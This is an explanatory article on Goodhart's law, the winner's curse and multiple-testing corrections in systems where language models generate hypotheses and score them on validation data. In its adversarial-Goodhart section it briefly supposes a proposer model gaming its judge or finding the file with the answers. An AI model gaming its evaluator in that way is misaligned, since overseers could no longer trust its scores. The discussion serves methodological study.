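# Goodhart's law and the selection of language-model hypotheses by a validation score

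## How hypotheses are generated, scored and selected

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to lose its usefulness once people start to aim at it. The idea comes from monetary economics, but it also applies to a newer practice, the use of large language models (programs trained on huge amounts of text to continue the text they are given) to find patterns in data. Such a model can read a few dozen restaurant reviews and propose rules about them, such as that reviews mentioning food safety come with low ratings. A program then checks each rule against thousands of other reviews and keeps the rules with the best scores. Researchers have used this procedure on congressional speeches, news headlines, hotel reviews and the output of other language models.

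A rule can score well because it is true, because it fits chance patterns in the dataset, or because it names something that accompanies the real cause. The score alone does not distinguish these cases. Trying more rules also improves the best score that chance alone is likely to produce.

### The loop

Most of these systems share one cycle. A language model, the *proposer*, receives a sample of the data and writes hypotheses. A *hypothesis*, or rule, is either a statement that someone can check on data, such as "texts in group A mention family more often", or a program that makes a prediction. A *judge*, usually another model and sometimes a person, decides for each example whether the hypothesis holds. The system uses these verdicts to compute a *selection statistic*, such as an accuracy or a difference between two averages, and ranks the hypotheses by it. The best hypotheses become the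 output or go back to the proposer for use in another round.

Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) built an early system of this kind in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*. Their proposer, GPT-3, could take in only five texts from each of two groups at a time, so many of its guesses reflected only those ten texts. They collected 60 guesses and had a second model re-rank them by checking, on 400 random pairs of texts, whether each guess told the two texts apart. They tested the system on 54 datasets for which people had already written the right description. With a mid-sized GPT-3 and no re-ranking, it came close to the human description on 4 of the 54. Re-ranking alone raised that to 17, and further training the proposer as well raised it to 33.

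The *validation set* is the set of examples a system uses to score its candidates and choose among them. A *holdout* is data that plays no part in proposing or choosing candidates and that the researcher examines only after the choice is final. Researchers use both terms loosely, so it helps to check how the data was used in each study.

Many systems also attach a *p-value* to each score, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no true effect. Suppose that talk of family is equally common in two large collections, and an analyst draws 200 texts from each. The two samples will still differ a little by luck. A p-value of 0.001 means that luck would produce a gap at least as wide as the observed one once in a thousand draws. The gap may still be small, since with thousands of texts even a difference of a few percentage points gets a tiny p-value.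 This probability is correct only if the analyst fixed the rule before looking at the sample.

### D5, step by step

In *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023) turned the cycle into a system called D5. It takes two text collections, A and B, and a sentence stating what the user wants to know, such as how the side effects of two drugs differ. It returns a list of rules that hold more often in one collection than in the other.

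The team gathered 675 such problems from business, politics, the arts, health and other fields, including 131 from machine learning. In some of the machine-learning problems, A holds text from one language model and B text from another, so a rule describes how the two models differ. In others, A holds inputs that a model handled correctly and B inputs that it got wrong, so a rule describes where the model errs. One problem compared two models at deciding whether a statement supports or undermines a claim. Among the undermining statements, "language that is positive or uplifting" was more common in those that only one model, Curie, misjudged. The team guessed that Curie had treated "undermining" as meaning negative in tone.

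D5 first cuts each collection in half, into an "exploration" half and a "validation" half. Everything the system does happens on the exploration half.

To propose hypotheses, the system first uses a small classifier that learns to tell collection A from collection B. It selects the texts the classifier labels most confidently, because random texts from two similar collections may show no visible difference. Up to 25 texts from each collection go into a prompt with the user's goal, and GPT-3 lists hypotheses. The system repeats this with other texts, gradually relaxing the confidence requirement, until it has 60 hypotheses. Some need rewriting before a judge can apply them to a single text. For example, "is more likely to include slang" becomes "includes slang".

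Next comes the judge, a smaller model called Flan-T5, which the team had trained further on 3,138 pairs of a rule and a text that crowd workers had rated. For a hypothesis h and a text x it returns T′(h, x), a number between 0 and 1 for how surely h is true of x. The selection statistic is a difference in means:

V′(h) = average of T′(h, x) over A − average of T′(h, x) over B

If the judge finds "mentions children or family" true of 30 percent of the texts in A and 19 percent of those in B, V′ is 0.11. A t-test, which checks whether two averages differ by more than sampling luck, converts the difference into a p-value, p′. D5 discards every hypothesis with p′ above 0.001 and reports the rest. Then it runs again with A and B swapped.

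In the vocabulary set out above, D5's exploration half is also its validation set, and the half that Zhong and colleagues call "validation" is a holdout. This double use weakens the p-values. If someone had written 60 false rules without seeing the texts, the expected number passing a cutoff of 0.001 would be only 0.06. But GPT-3 wrote its rules after reading texts from the same half, and the filter had chosen those texts because they looked different. This matters more in small datasets, because the fifty texts in a prompt would be a quarter of a dataset of two hundred but only a small part of one with thousands.

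Across the 675 problems D5 reported 3,296 discoveries, about five per problem. Checking one properly meant paying people to read texts from the holdout, three raters to a text, and the team could afford 21. They picked ones that were relevant, typical of likely uses, judgeable without expertise, and likely to reach a small p-value with fewer than 200 texts. Thirteen passed, under a procedure that holds the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false hypotheses among those accepted, to 10 percent. Four of the thirteen show the range:

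| Rule | V′ (model judge, exploration half) | V (human judges, holdout) | p′ | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mentions lack of legroom | 0.38 | 0.16 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴⁵ | 0.001 |
| mentions children or family | 0.11 | 0.08 | 8.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.00001 |
| uses vivid imagery and metaphors | 0.45 | 0.09 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁶⁴ | 0.025 |
| mentions disasters and crimes | 0.09 | 0.03 | 4.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.07 |

All thirteen rules that passed scored lower in the human check, with the average falling from 0.29 to about 0.12. The p-values rose partly because the human check used far fewer texts, but sample size does not explain why the difference itself shrank. Both the texts and the judge changed between the columns, so the figures do not show how much of the drop comes from selection and how much from Flan-T5 detecting imagery where people do not. The order of the rules held up better than the size of their scores, with a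 rank correlation of 0.71 between the two sets of scores.

Even a rule that passes on the holdout shows only that a feature is associated with a collection. The family rule, for example, came from comparing happy moments described by women with those described by men. Zhong and colleagues point out that women might mention other people of all kinds more often, including family.

### Rules revised from mistakes

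D5 proposes once and filters once. HypoGeniC, the system of Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Generation with Large Language Models*, keeps going. It starts with a small bank of hypotheses and works through labeled training examples one at a time. On each example, the hypotheses with the highest current reward each make a prediction, and the system updates their rewards:

reward = accuracy so far + α √(log t / n)

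Here n is the number of examples on which the system has tried the hypothesis, t is the number of steps so far, and α sets the weight of the second term. That term is an exploration bonus borrowed from the theory of slot-machine gambling, where a player must divide pulls between a machine that has paid well and machines hardly tried. With α = 0.5 at step 100, for example, a rule that was right on 65 percent of 20 examples gets a reward of 0.89 and ranks ahead of a rule that was right on 72 percent of 80 examples, which gets 0.84.

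When enough of the leading hypotheses fail on an example, the system adds it to a bank of mistakes. Once the bank is full, the proposer reads the mistakes and writes new hypotheses to account for them. The system then keeps the hypotheses with the highest rewards, whether old or new. This is *adaptive search*, in which earlier scores influence which hypotheses the system tries next. Because the number and content of the hypotheses depend on the data, no one can list the tests in advance.

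Zhou and colleagues used 200 training examples per task and tested on 300 others. Compared with showing the model three worked examples, the rules improved accuracy by 13.9 percent for spotting fake hotel reviews and by 3.3 percent for guessing which of two headlines drew more clicks. With 300 test examples, an accuracy near 60 percent is uncertain by five or six points either way, so the gain on headlines is weak evidence, while the gain on reviews is much stronger.

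Newer systems also use accepted hypotheses to generate new ones. In *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026), the system adds each accepted hypothesis to the generator's prompt for the next round, with instructions to find a plausible hypothesis that differs from those already there. A false hypothesis accepted early would then influence every later proposal.

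### Features first, words afterwards

*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduced HypotheSAEs, which reverses the order by selecting before a language model has written any hypotheses. It first converts each text into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers representing the text's content. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then represents each embedding with a handful of active features out of roughly a thousand. Because so few can be active at once, a feature tends to match a single recognizable idea. A regression selects the features that predict the outcome, with a penalty increased until exactly the desired number remain. A language model, GPT-4o, then reads texts in which a chosen feature is strongly or weakly active and describes the difference. It writes three candidate labels, and a cheaper model tests which one fits the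 feature best.

A short theorem justifies the detour. Let S be the gap in average outcome between texts that have a property and texts that lack it, with outcomes scaled from 0 to 1. Then

S(label) ≥ S(feature) − δ

where δ measures how badly the label matches the feature. Concretely, δ is one minus the worse of the label's precision and recall, divided by a factor close to 1 when the property is rare. If a label matches its feature with 90 percent precision and recall, and 95 percent of texts lack the property, δ is about 0.105, and a feature with a gap of 0.26 guarantees a label with a gap of at least 0.155. The guarantee concerns true gaps. It does nothing for a feature whose gap looks wide only because the regression picked the widest of a thousand.

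Movva and colleagues generated 20 hypotheses for each of three datasets (headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches in Congress). They had a model apply the hypotheses to texts that had played no part in the search, then entered all 20 for each dataset into one regression. To allow for 20 tests, they divided the usual significance cutoff of 0.05 by 20. Of the 60 hypotheses, 45 passed. When HypoGeniC was run on the same data within a cost limit, 20 of its 60 hypotheses passed. The 15 that failed in the first group are not necessarily false, because a hypothesis that largely repeats another can lose its significance when both are in the same regression.

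The selection step can also use other statistical models. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) does this to hold chosen background variables fixed during the search. Other work applies the method to language models themselves. One rule in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) is that Grok-4's answers include requests for more context or detail, with a difference of 45.6 percentage points from GPT-5.

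### Goodhart's law, in two wordings

Goodhart's law is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who spent many years at the Bank of England. In the early 1970s, central banks began to use the money supply to guide policy and control inflation. Each country tended to choose the measure of the money supply that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdowns looked worst for the measures the banks had chosen. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed" on it "for control purposes". In a first-person account that a central-banking blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls this a "humorous, throwaway line" with only limited observation behind it.

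The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, rather than Goodhart, wrote the best-known version of the law. In a 1997 article on audit in British universities, she wrote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She was drawing on Keith Hoskin, an accounting scholar who had worded the law similarly a year earlier.

The two wordings differ slightly in scope. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that the original concerns real regularities. For example, sales of wedding rings predict births a year or so later, and the correlation is not accidental. But if a government restricted ring sales to slow population growth, couples would marry without rings and the correlation would collapse. Steele adds that spurious regularities also matter, but they are not the point of the law.

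A file of old reviews does not change its behavior when a program searches it for hypotheses, so the main problem with selecting by validation score is usually that the best score overstates how good the hypothesis is. Strathern's version of Goodhart's law covers this problem because it does not specify why a measure goes bad. Goodhart's own example may also involve it. If a central bank picks the series with the best past fit, the fit will on average be worse afterwards, even if nobody reacts to the policy. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that share the name.

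Goodhart's 1975 wording applies in full once someone uses a selected rule to control something. *HypoEval* (Li, Li and Tan, 2025) generates hypotheses about what makes a summary or a story good and uses them as rubrics for grading machine-written text. It keeps the five rubrics that correlate best with 30 human scores, the same 30 used in the search for hypotheses. On other texts, its grades agreed with human grades 11.86 percent better on average than those of G-Eval, an established automatic grader. No writer in that test was trying to satisfy the rubrics, but a developer who trained a model to score well on them would be putting pressure on the correlation in Goodhart's sense.

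### What language models change in data dredging

Trying many hypotheses on one dataset and reporting those that look significant is an old problem that statisticians call data dredging. Language models make hypotheses much cheaper to generate, but careful checking is still expensive. HypotheSAEs produced its 20 hypotheses about the congressional speeches in 18 minutes for $1.29. The D5 team paid about $1,500 to have people check 21 discoveries, or about $70 each, and checking all 3,296 at that rate would have cost around $235,000. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) argues for matching large-scale generation with equally large-scale statistical testing, but few budgets will cover this when the testing needs human readers.

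Counting the tests has also become harder. An analyst who tests 200 spreadsheet columns against an outcome knows the number of tests, which the classical corrections for multiple testing require. The rules that someone could write in English cannot be listed this way, and the number of rules actually written is a poor substitute because many are redundant. For example, D5 could report both that reviews mention "the rude and unprofessional attitude of the staff" and that they mention "the staff being rude and unhelpful". In a side experiment with GPT-3, about a third of the valid hypotheses were variations on another one. Counting is easier with HypotheSAEs because its regression searches a fixed dictionary of features.

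A language model also brings prior knowledge, which older searches through word counts lacked. Some of this knowledge helps. In the D5 paper's own ratings, 79 percent of the proposer's hypotheses were fully relevant when it was given the user's goal, against 52 percent when it was not. A hypothesis that made sense before anyone looked at the data is also more likely to be true than one drawn at random, so a given p-value deserves more trust when the proposer is good at picking plausible hypotheses. But the model's prior knowledge also includes stereotypes. If the proposer and the judge both associate women with writing about family, a hypothesis that says so can score well with little support from the texts.

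The model may also have been trained on the data already. Zhou and colleagues avoided standard tasks such as telling positive from negative reviews, because a model would probably know the rules beforehand. But on their tweet task, GPT-3.5 did about as well from three worked examples as from generated hypotheses, and they suspected this was because its training text included many tweets. Their headlines come from a public archive released in 2021, and Movva and colleagues' speeches date from 2005 to 2007 and have been studied by other scholars. The training data of a proposer trained on the open internet may include the examples, the outcomes, or a published analysis of both. This is a form of *leakage*, in which a hypothesis draws on information about the answer that will not be available when the hypothesis is used. An ordinary holdout does not prevent it, because setting aside part of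 a public dataset does not remove that part from the model's training data.

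## Theory: what choosing the best score does to that score

### Sixty worthless rules

Suppose a proposer writes 60 rules for telling fake hotel reviews from real ones, none of which has any connection with the answer. A program scores each rule on the same 200 reviews, half of them fake. Every rule has a true accuracy of 50 percent, meaning it would be right half the time on an endless supply of new reviews. Its score on these 200 will still differ from 50 percent by luck.

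The standard error, the usual measure of that luck, is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) ≈ 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points. If someone picked one rule before seeing any scores, its score would fall between 43 and 57 percent about 95 times in 100.

The best of the 60 usually scores above that range. Let Φ(z) be the probability that a single worthless rule scores less than z standard errors above 50 percent. If the rules' scores are independent, the probability that all 60 fall below that point is Φ(z)⁶⁰. This equals one half when Φ(z) is 0.9885, which happens at z = 2.27, a score of 58.0 percent. So in half of such searches, the best worthless rule scores 58 percent or more. The average best score is 58.2 percent.

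An analyst who tests the winner as though it were the only rule gets a p-value of about 0.01 (one-sided, counting only scores above 50 percent). That is the correct probability for a rule picked in advance. A search calls for a different probability, the chance that at least one of m worthless rules passes the cutoff α. For independent rules it is

1 − (1 − α)^m

The *family-wise error rate* is the probability of accepting at least one false hypothesis among all those tested. Every rule here is false, so the formula gives this rate directly. With 60 rules, it is 95 percent at a cutoff of 0.05. At D5's cutoff of 0.001 it is 6 percent, provided that the rules were written without looking at the data.

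| Independent worthless rules | Average best score on 200 cases | Chance of a false positive at 0.05 | Chance of a false positive at 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 5% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 55.4% | 40% | 1% |
| 60 | 58.2% | 95% | 6% |
| 1,000 | 61.5% | over 99.9% | 63% |

The best score rises slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of rules. Adding reviews lowers it faster than removing rules does. With 800 reviews, the standard error halves, and the best of 60 worthless rules averages only 54.1 percent.

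### When some rules are better than others

The hypotheses in a real batch differ in accuracy. Suppose the true accuracies of the 60 rules follow a bell curve with a mean of 52 percent and a standard deviation of 2 points. Each score is then the rule's true accuracy plus its luck on the 200 cases, which has a standard deviation of 3.54 points. Variances of independent quantities add, so the variance of the scores is 2² + 3.54² = 16.5, and their standard deviation is 4.06 points. The best of 60 draws from a bell curve is on average 2.32 standard deviations above the mean, which here is a score of 61.4 percent.

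Differences in quality account for only 4 of the 16.5 units of variance, or 24 percent. For a rule with score s, the best estimate of its true accuracy is therefore

52 + 0.24 × (s − 52)

For the winner this gives 54.3 percent, plus or minus about 1.7 points. The winner will lose seven points on average on new reviews, an example of regression to the mean. A rule that finishes first among 60 usually has both quality and luck, and only the quality carries over to new data.

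The same winning score can correspond to different true accuracies in different searches. The best of 1,000 worthless rules also scores about 61 percent, but its true accuracy is 50 percent. Anyone who wants to correct a winning score has to know or estimate what the other candidates were like.

Statisticians call the shortfall the *winner's curse*, a name from auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the value of the lot. Decision analysts usually call it the *optimizer's curse*, a name James Smith and Robert Winkler introduced in 2006. Their simplest case, which the forum article *Optimizer's curse* quotes, has three options that are all worth zero. An analyst estimates each one with an independent error whose standard deviation is 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so if the analyst picks that option, it will be worth 0.85 less than its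 estimate on average.

The curse shrinks as the options become easier to tell apart, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. In *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), they recalculated the disappointment after a reader found a mistake in their simulation. When neighboring options differ by one standard deviation of the estimation error, the analyst picks the best option 73 percent of the time, and the average disappointment is 0.54 rather than the 0.22 in the original article. With gaps twice as wide, the analyst picks the best option 92 percent of the time, but the estimate for the chosen option is still too high by an average of 0.21.

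*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, recounts that their solution used a hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which estimates the spread of true values from the scores themselves. In the example, the 60 scores have a variance of about 16.5. Sampling luck explains 12.5 of it, so the remaining 4 must come from differences in quality. This estimate is rough with only 60 scores, and the remainder could easily come out as 1 or 7, so the winner's estimated accuracy could be anywhere from about 52.7 to 55.4 percent.

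### When the top scorer is still the right choice

The correction pulls every score toward 52 percent by the same proportion, so the rule with the highest score still has the highest expected accuracy. Picking that rule gains about 2.3 points over picking at random. The best of the 60 rules has a true accuracy near 56.6 percent, but 200 cases are too few to identify it reliably.

A longer search still helps. With 1,000 rules from the same bell curve, the best score averages 65.2 percent and the winner's true accuracy averages 55.2 percent. Going from 60 rules to 1,000 raises the average best score by almost four points and the winner's average accuracy by less than one.

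This reasoning assumes that the evidence about every rule is equally good. Suppose one rule was right on 13 of 20 cases, or 65 percent, and another on 120 of 200, or 60 percent. The standard error for 20 cases is 11 points, so only 3 percent of the first rule's lead over the average is likely to be real, and its expected accuracy is 52.4 percent. The second rule's expected accuracy is 53.9 percent, but choosing by raw score would pick the first. HypoGeniC can run into this problem because its exploration bonus makes sense during the search but is misleading when used for the final ranking.

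The ranking can also change when the rules come from different sources. If rules grounded in earlier research average 54 percent accuracy and free guesses average 51, each with a spread of 2 points, then a grounded rule that scores 59 has an expected accuracy of 55.2 percent, compared with 53.4 percent for a guess that scores 61.

Inflation matters most when a team compares the winner with something outside the search. If the team already uses a rule with a well-established accuracy of 55 percent, it should keep that rule even though the new winner scored 61.4 percent, because selection inflated the winner's score.

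### Rules that resemble each other

The figures so far assume that the rules succeed and fail independently, but language models often write the same idea several times, as D5 did. If 60 worthless rules are really 20 ideas in three wordings each, there are only 20 independent chances of a high score by luck, and the expected best score falls from 58.2 to 56.6 percent.

Partial overlap also reduces the inflation. If two worthless rules give the same answer on a share q of the cases, their scores have a correlation of 2q − 1. When every pair has a correlation r, each rule's luck has one part that all the rules share and one part of its own. Choosing the best rule exploits only the second part, so the expected inflation is multiplied by √(1 − r). Rules that agree on 75 percent of cases have r = 0.5, and the best of 60 averages 55.8 percent. At 95 percent agreement, it averages 52.6 percent.

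The shared part creates a different risk because it can raise all the scores at once. With 95 percent agreement, it raises the whole batch by five points or more on about one dataset in fifteen. Sixty similar rules that all score 55 percent are therefore hardly better evidence than one.

Correlation also lowers the chance of a false positive below 1 − (1 − α)^m. That chance never exceeds m × α, however the rules are related, and the Bonferroni correction uses this bound. For 60 rules fixed in advance and a cutoff of 0.001, the bound is 6 percent, almost the same as the chance for independent rules.

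Chen and Li (2026), in *When the Winner's Curse Protects*, found a case where the winner's curse makes a test safer. A team picks the best of several versions of a language model by its score on a panel of test items, trains the winner further, and then tests whether the new version is better. If the team reuses the panel, the old version's score includes the luck that helped it win, and the new version usually inherits only some of that luck, so the measured improvement tends to be too small. Chen and Li prove that a standard paired test on the reused items keeps the chance of approving a useless update at or below the test's nominal level, however strongly the candidates' answers are correlated. Reuse also saves money because the old version's answers are already available. With a budget of 256 new evaluations, a team can compare the two versions on 256 reused items or 128 fresh ones. But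 in the two experiments Chen and Li planned in advance, reuse did not produce more accurate final models than fresh items at the same budget.

The proof assumes that the team fixes the method of further training before seeing any scores on the panel. Chen and Li construct a case in which someone chooses the new version by looking at the same items and the guarantee fails. A program that rewrites its best rule after reading that rule's mistakes on the validation set has the same problem.

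### Searches that learn from their scores

An adaptive search can inflate the best score much more than a fixed list of the same length.

A classic example is Freedman's paradox, which the statistician David Freedman described in 1983. He filled a table with random numbers, using 100 rows, 50 columns of predictors and one column for the outcome. He first ran a regression on all 50 predictors and found nothing remarkable. He then kept only the predictors with p-values below 0.25 and ran the regression again. The new result looked highly significant, although the table contained only noise.

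The second test treats the surviving predictors as if they had been chosen in advance. Among 50 useless predictors, 12 or 13 will on average have a p-value below 0.25. The survivors' p-values are spread between 0 and 0.25, so about one in five is below 0.05, whereas with a valid test, one in twenty would be. As a group, the survivors look even stronger, because the first step removed nearly all the predictors that would have shown how weak the whole set was.

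A simple attack on the sixty-rule example shows how large this effect can be. The attacker scores the 60 worthless rules on the 200 reviews and reverses each rule that scores below 50 percent, so that it answers "fake" where it used to answer "real". The attacker then combines all 60 into one rule that takes a majority vote.

After the reversals, each rule is right on an average of 52.8 percent of the validation cases, because luck moves a score by 2.8 points on average and every deviation now counts in the rule's favor. A vote adds up these small advantages. For k rules and n cases, the expected score of the vote on the validation set is approximately

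Φ(√(2k / πn))

With k = 60 and n = 200 this is Φ(0.44), or 67 percent, but the vote is right only half the time on new reviews. The search used only 61 scores. A fixed list would need more than half a million independent worthless rules for its best score to average 67 percent. With 1,000 rules, the vote reaches 96 percent, compared with 61.5 percent for the best rule on a fixed list of the same length.

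The attack works because each score contains a little information about the answers. A score of 53 percent shows that a rule agrees with the answers on six more reviews than expected, but not which reviews it gets right. By combining many rules, the vote recovers most of the answers to these particular 200 reviews. Correcting for 61 hypotheses does not prevent this, because a score of 67 percent has a p-value below one in a million, which is still tiny when multiplied by 61. The correction should count every vote the procedure could have built, which is 2⁶⁰ because each of the 60 rules could be reversed or left alone.

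This is close to a worst case. A proposer that writes single English sentences can't easily express a vote among 60 reversed rules, although a hypothesis written as a program could contain one. Feedback can also make a search repetitive. If the proposer responds to each score by slightly rewording the current best rule, its candidates overlap heavily, and the inflation may be smaller than for a varied list. We therefore can't infer much about the inflation from the number of rounds without knowing how the system uses its feedback.

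### Four mechanisms under one name

In all these examples, sampling luck makes the score wrong. Manheim and Garrabrant count this as one of four mechanisms they group under Goodhart's law. They write G for the goal, here a rule's true quality, and M for the measure that stands in for it, here the rule's validation score.

**Regressional Goodhart** explains the sixty-rule example. The measure M equals the goal plus noise, so choosing a high M selects for both. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the most fundamental of the four forms and say that no inexact measure avoids it. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems for AI systems that are part of the world they reason about, calls it the easiest form to beat and advises readers to "just use Bayes". The two statements concern different losses. Bayesian reasoning corrects the estimate for the chosen rule from 61.4 to 54.3 percent, but it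 cannot recover the 2.3 points between that figure and the 56.6 percent of the truly best rule.

If quality and error are independent and both follow bell curves, harder selection keeps improving quality. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) calls this case benign. As the threshold for M rises, the correlation between M and G among the candidates above it falls toward zero, but their average G keeps growing in proportion to a/(a + b), where a is the variance of quality and b the variance of the error. In the sixty-rule example, this ratio is the 0.24 used above.

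Majka and El-Mhamdi also let the error depend on quality. With a covariance c between them, the ratio becomes (a + c)/(a + b + 2c). Their result assumes that quality varies more than the error, which does not hold for rules scored on 200 cases. With a = 4 and b = 12.5, a covariance of −4 brings the ratio to zero, so the top-scoring rule is no better than a random pick. A more negative covariance makes it worse than random. The covariance would be negative if a judge tended to overrate weak rules, for instance because vague rules seem to fit many texts. D5's rule about vivid imagery did far better with the model judge than with people, which raises this concern, though one rule is not enough to establish a tendency.

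**Extremal Goodhart** occurs when selection pushes M into a range where its usual relationship with G fails. One cause is a simplified model, such as a rule that longer headlines draw more clicks, which may hold between five and fifteen words but not at sixty. Another is a change in the process that produces the scores. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for. *Embedded Agency* likens regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation, and describes the extremal kind as harder to anticipate.

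In a search for rules, a very high score can signal such a change. A worthless rule fixed in advance has less than one chance in a billion of scoring 72 percent on 200 cases. If one rule scores 95 percent while the rest score between 45 and 60, luck is not a plausible explanation. The rule may depend on a strong effect or on leakage, such as a line of boilerplate that appears only in the fake reviews. In either case, it would be wrong to shrink its score by the usual 76 percent.

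The shape of the error distribution determines how harmful extreme selection is. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) analyzes the top-scoring candidates when the error is independent of the goal. With a bell-shaped error, the correlation between measure and goal weakens very slowly. With an exponential error and a goal that has an upper limit, further selection beyond a certain point neither raises nor lowers the average goal value. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that huge errors are more common than huge successes, the correlation among the top scorers can become negative.

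For such thick-tailed errors, they derive a rough limit on selection. If measure and goal have a correlation of 0.9, keeping less than the top 49 percent of candidates can be counterproductive. Keeping only the top 1 percent safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. These limits would rule out almost every search for hypotheses, but they do not apply to sampling luck in an accuracy score, because an average over 200 right-or-wrong answers has thin tails. Such luck cannot by itself make the top scorer worse than a typical candidate. Thick tails can come from leakage, from a judge that is occasionally very wrong, or from data with rare enormous values, such as financial returns.

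**Causal Goodhart** requires someone to act on the measure or its causes. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a teacher who trains students in general test-taking skills. Two tests that used to agree may then agree less, because those skills were one reason the same students did well on both, and the teacher has changed them. A selected hypothesis can fail in the same way if it names a spurious feature. Suppose headlines with numbers get more clicks only because editors put numbers on their most popular topics. A rule that favors headlines with numbers will predict clicks correctly, and a holdout from the same archive will confirm it, but the rule will fail when an editor starts adding numbers to other headlines.

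Researchers disagree about what counts as causal Goodhart. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of what happens when language models are optimized too hard against a learned score, counts some cases of pure selection. In its example, longer answers tend to be better because informative answers are both longer and better, but a system that selects for length gets longer answers that are no better. Manheim and Garrabrant would call this regressional or extremal, because nobody has intervened. Under their definition, a program that only sorts existing rules by score never produces causal Goodhart, though a person who then uses the top-scoring rule to change something can.

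**Adversarial Goodhart** involves a second agent with its own goal. Manheim and Garrabrant include the cobra effect, named after a possibly untrue story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. In a hypothesis search, the second agent would be the proposer, and it would game the evaluator. A proposer that only writes 60 guesses does not have the goal of raising their scores. That changes if developers train it to produce hypotheses that the judge accepts, because training then favors wording that gets accepted, whether or not the hypothesis is true. A proposer that can run code might also find the file with the answers. The 2022 study described its models as too weak for this kind of deliberate manipulation and warned that its results might not hold for more capable ones. Testing the hypotheses on new texts offers little protection if the same judge scores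 them, because the judge's weaknesses carry over.

### Is overfitting an instance of Goodhart's law?

Overfitting means fitting a dataset so closely that performance on new data suffers. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say that it "can be regarded as an instance of Goodhart's law". In their framework, G is a model's accuracy on all possible data and M is its accuracy on the sample at hand. The two usually agree well for a model picked at random. Once training or selection aims at M, they agree less well among the highest-scoring models, as expected from Strathern's wording. In some cases, further training even lowers accuracy on new data while the training score continues to rise. This decline is not inevitable, since El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out that large neural networks often do best on new data when they fit their training data perfectly.

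The forum post *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the regressional variant is not Goodhart's law. If a basketball coach picks players by height, a seven-foot player is still better on average than one who is six foot three. Height was an imperfect measure before anyone used it for selection, and it is no worse among tall players. On this view, failing to find the best option with an imperfect measure is ordinary error, and only losses beyond that should be called Goodhart's law. Manheim replied that his later paper with Garrabrant had already conceded or addressed several of the post's points.

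Goodhart's own later work also distinguishes Goodhart's law from overfitting. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, model a statistician who fits a prediction formula to unmanipulated data and then publishes it. The people it will be applied to can change their own data at a cost. If raising a variable by x costs (c/2)x² and the formula gives that variable a weight of β, each person raises it by β/c, and the prediction is too high by β²/c. They call this excess "Goodhart bias". They describe overfitting separately, as the high variance of a formula whose weights are too loosely constrained. The Goodhart bias would remain even with unlimited unmanipulated data and no overfitting.

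Part of the disagreement comes from using a score both to rank rules and to estimate their accuracy. In the sixty-rule example, the score ranks rules as the forum post describes, since a higher score still means a better rule on average. As an estimate of accuracy, the score fits Strathern's sentence. It is right on average for any rule picked in advance but seven points too high for the winner, and choosing the winner by its score causes the error. Goodhart's 1975 wording fits less well, because when all 60 rules are worthless, there is no regularity between score and quality to collapse.

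The choice of name matters when people use it to choose a remedy. Scoring the winner on fresh data from the same source exposes overfitting, but it doesn't show how people will behave once they know the rule. In Hennessy and Goodhart's model, a penalty on large weights both reduces overfitting and gives people less reason to manipulate their data. With these costs, their exact correction for manipulation lowers the formula's constant term by the expected excess, which does not reduce overfitting.

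## Theory: corrections for many tests and repeated looks

### Four procedures for a fixed list

Suppose someone wrote 60 rules before looking at any data, then computed a p-value for each. The five smallest are 0.0004, 0.0011, 0.0024, 0.0031 and 0.009, and the other 55 are too large to pass any of the procedures below. All five are under the usual cutoff of 0.05, but if all 60 rules were worthless, three would still be under it on average.

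The *Bonferroni correction* divides the cutoff by the number of tests. Here that gives 0.05/60, or 0.00083, and only the rule with a p-value of 0.0004 passes. The correction keeps the family-wise error rate at or below 5 percent however the rules are related, provided that each p-value is correct on its own. It also lowers power, the chance that a test detects a real effect. A rule with a true accuracy of 60 percent, scored on 200 cases, passes a single test at 0.05 about 89 percent of the time, but passes at the Bonferroni cutoff only 37 percent of the time.

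*Holm's procedure* compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/60, the next with 0.05/59, then 0.05/58, and stops at the first failure. The cutoff can rise because, if the rule that just passed is real, only 59 others could produce a false positive. In the example, the second-smallest p-value, 0.0011, is above 0.05/59, so Holm also keeps one rule. It gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni without further assumptions and never keeps fewer rules, but the gain is small unless many rules pass.

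The *Benjamini-Hochberg procedure* controls the false discovery rate instead. It compares the k-th smallest p-value with k × 0.05/60, finds the largest k that passes, and keeps the first k rules, even if one of them missed its own cutoff. Here the fourth p-value, 0.0031, is below its cutoff of 0.0033, and the fifth fails, so the procedure keeps four rules. At the 0.0033 cutoff, the test has a 55 percent chance of detecting the rule whose accuracy is 60 percent.

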